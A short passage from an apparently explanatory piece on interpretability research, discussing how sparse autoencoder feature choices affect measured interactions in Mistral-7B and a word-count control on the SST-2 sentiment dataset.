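The number of interactions in an explanation also depends partly on how the experimenter divides up the model or the text. The researchers replaced the 16 SAE features with random mixtures of the same features, keeping their total contribution unchanged. The mixtures had more interactions than the original features in all 18 combinations. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, individual effects left a median of 2% of the variance unexplained with the SAE features and 12% with the mixtures.

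Some tasks may also be too simple for interactions to help. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) includes a useful control for this. On the sentiment dataset SST-2, it compares a classifier that uses SAE features with one that uses only word counts. If word counts work almost as well, the dataset is a poor place to look for the benefits of interactions, even if a few of its sentences contain phrases like "never fails".
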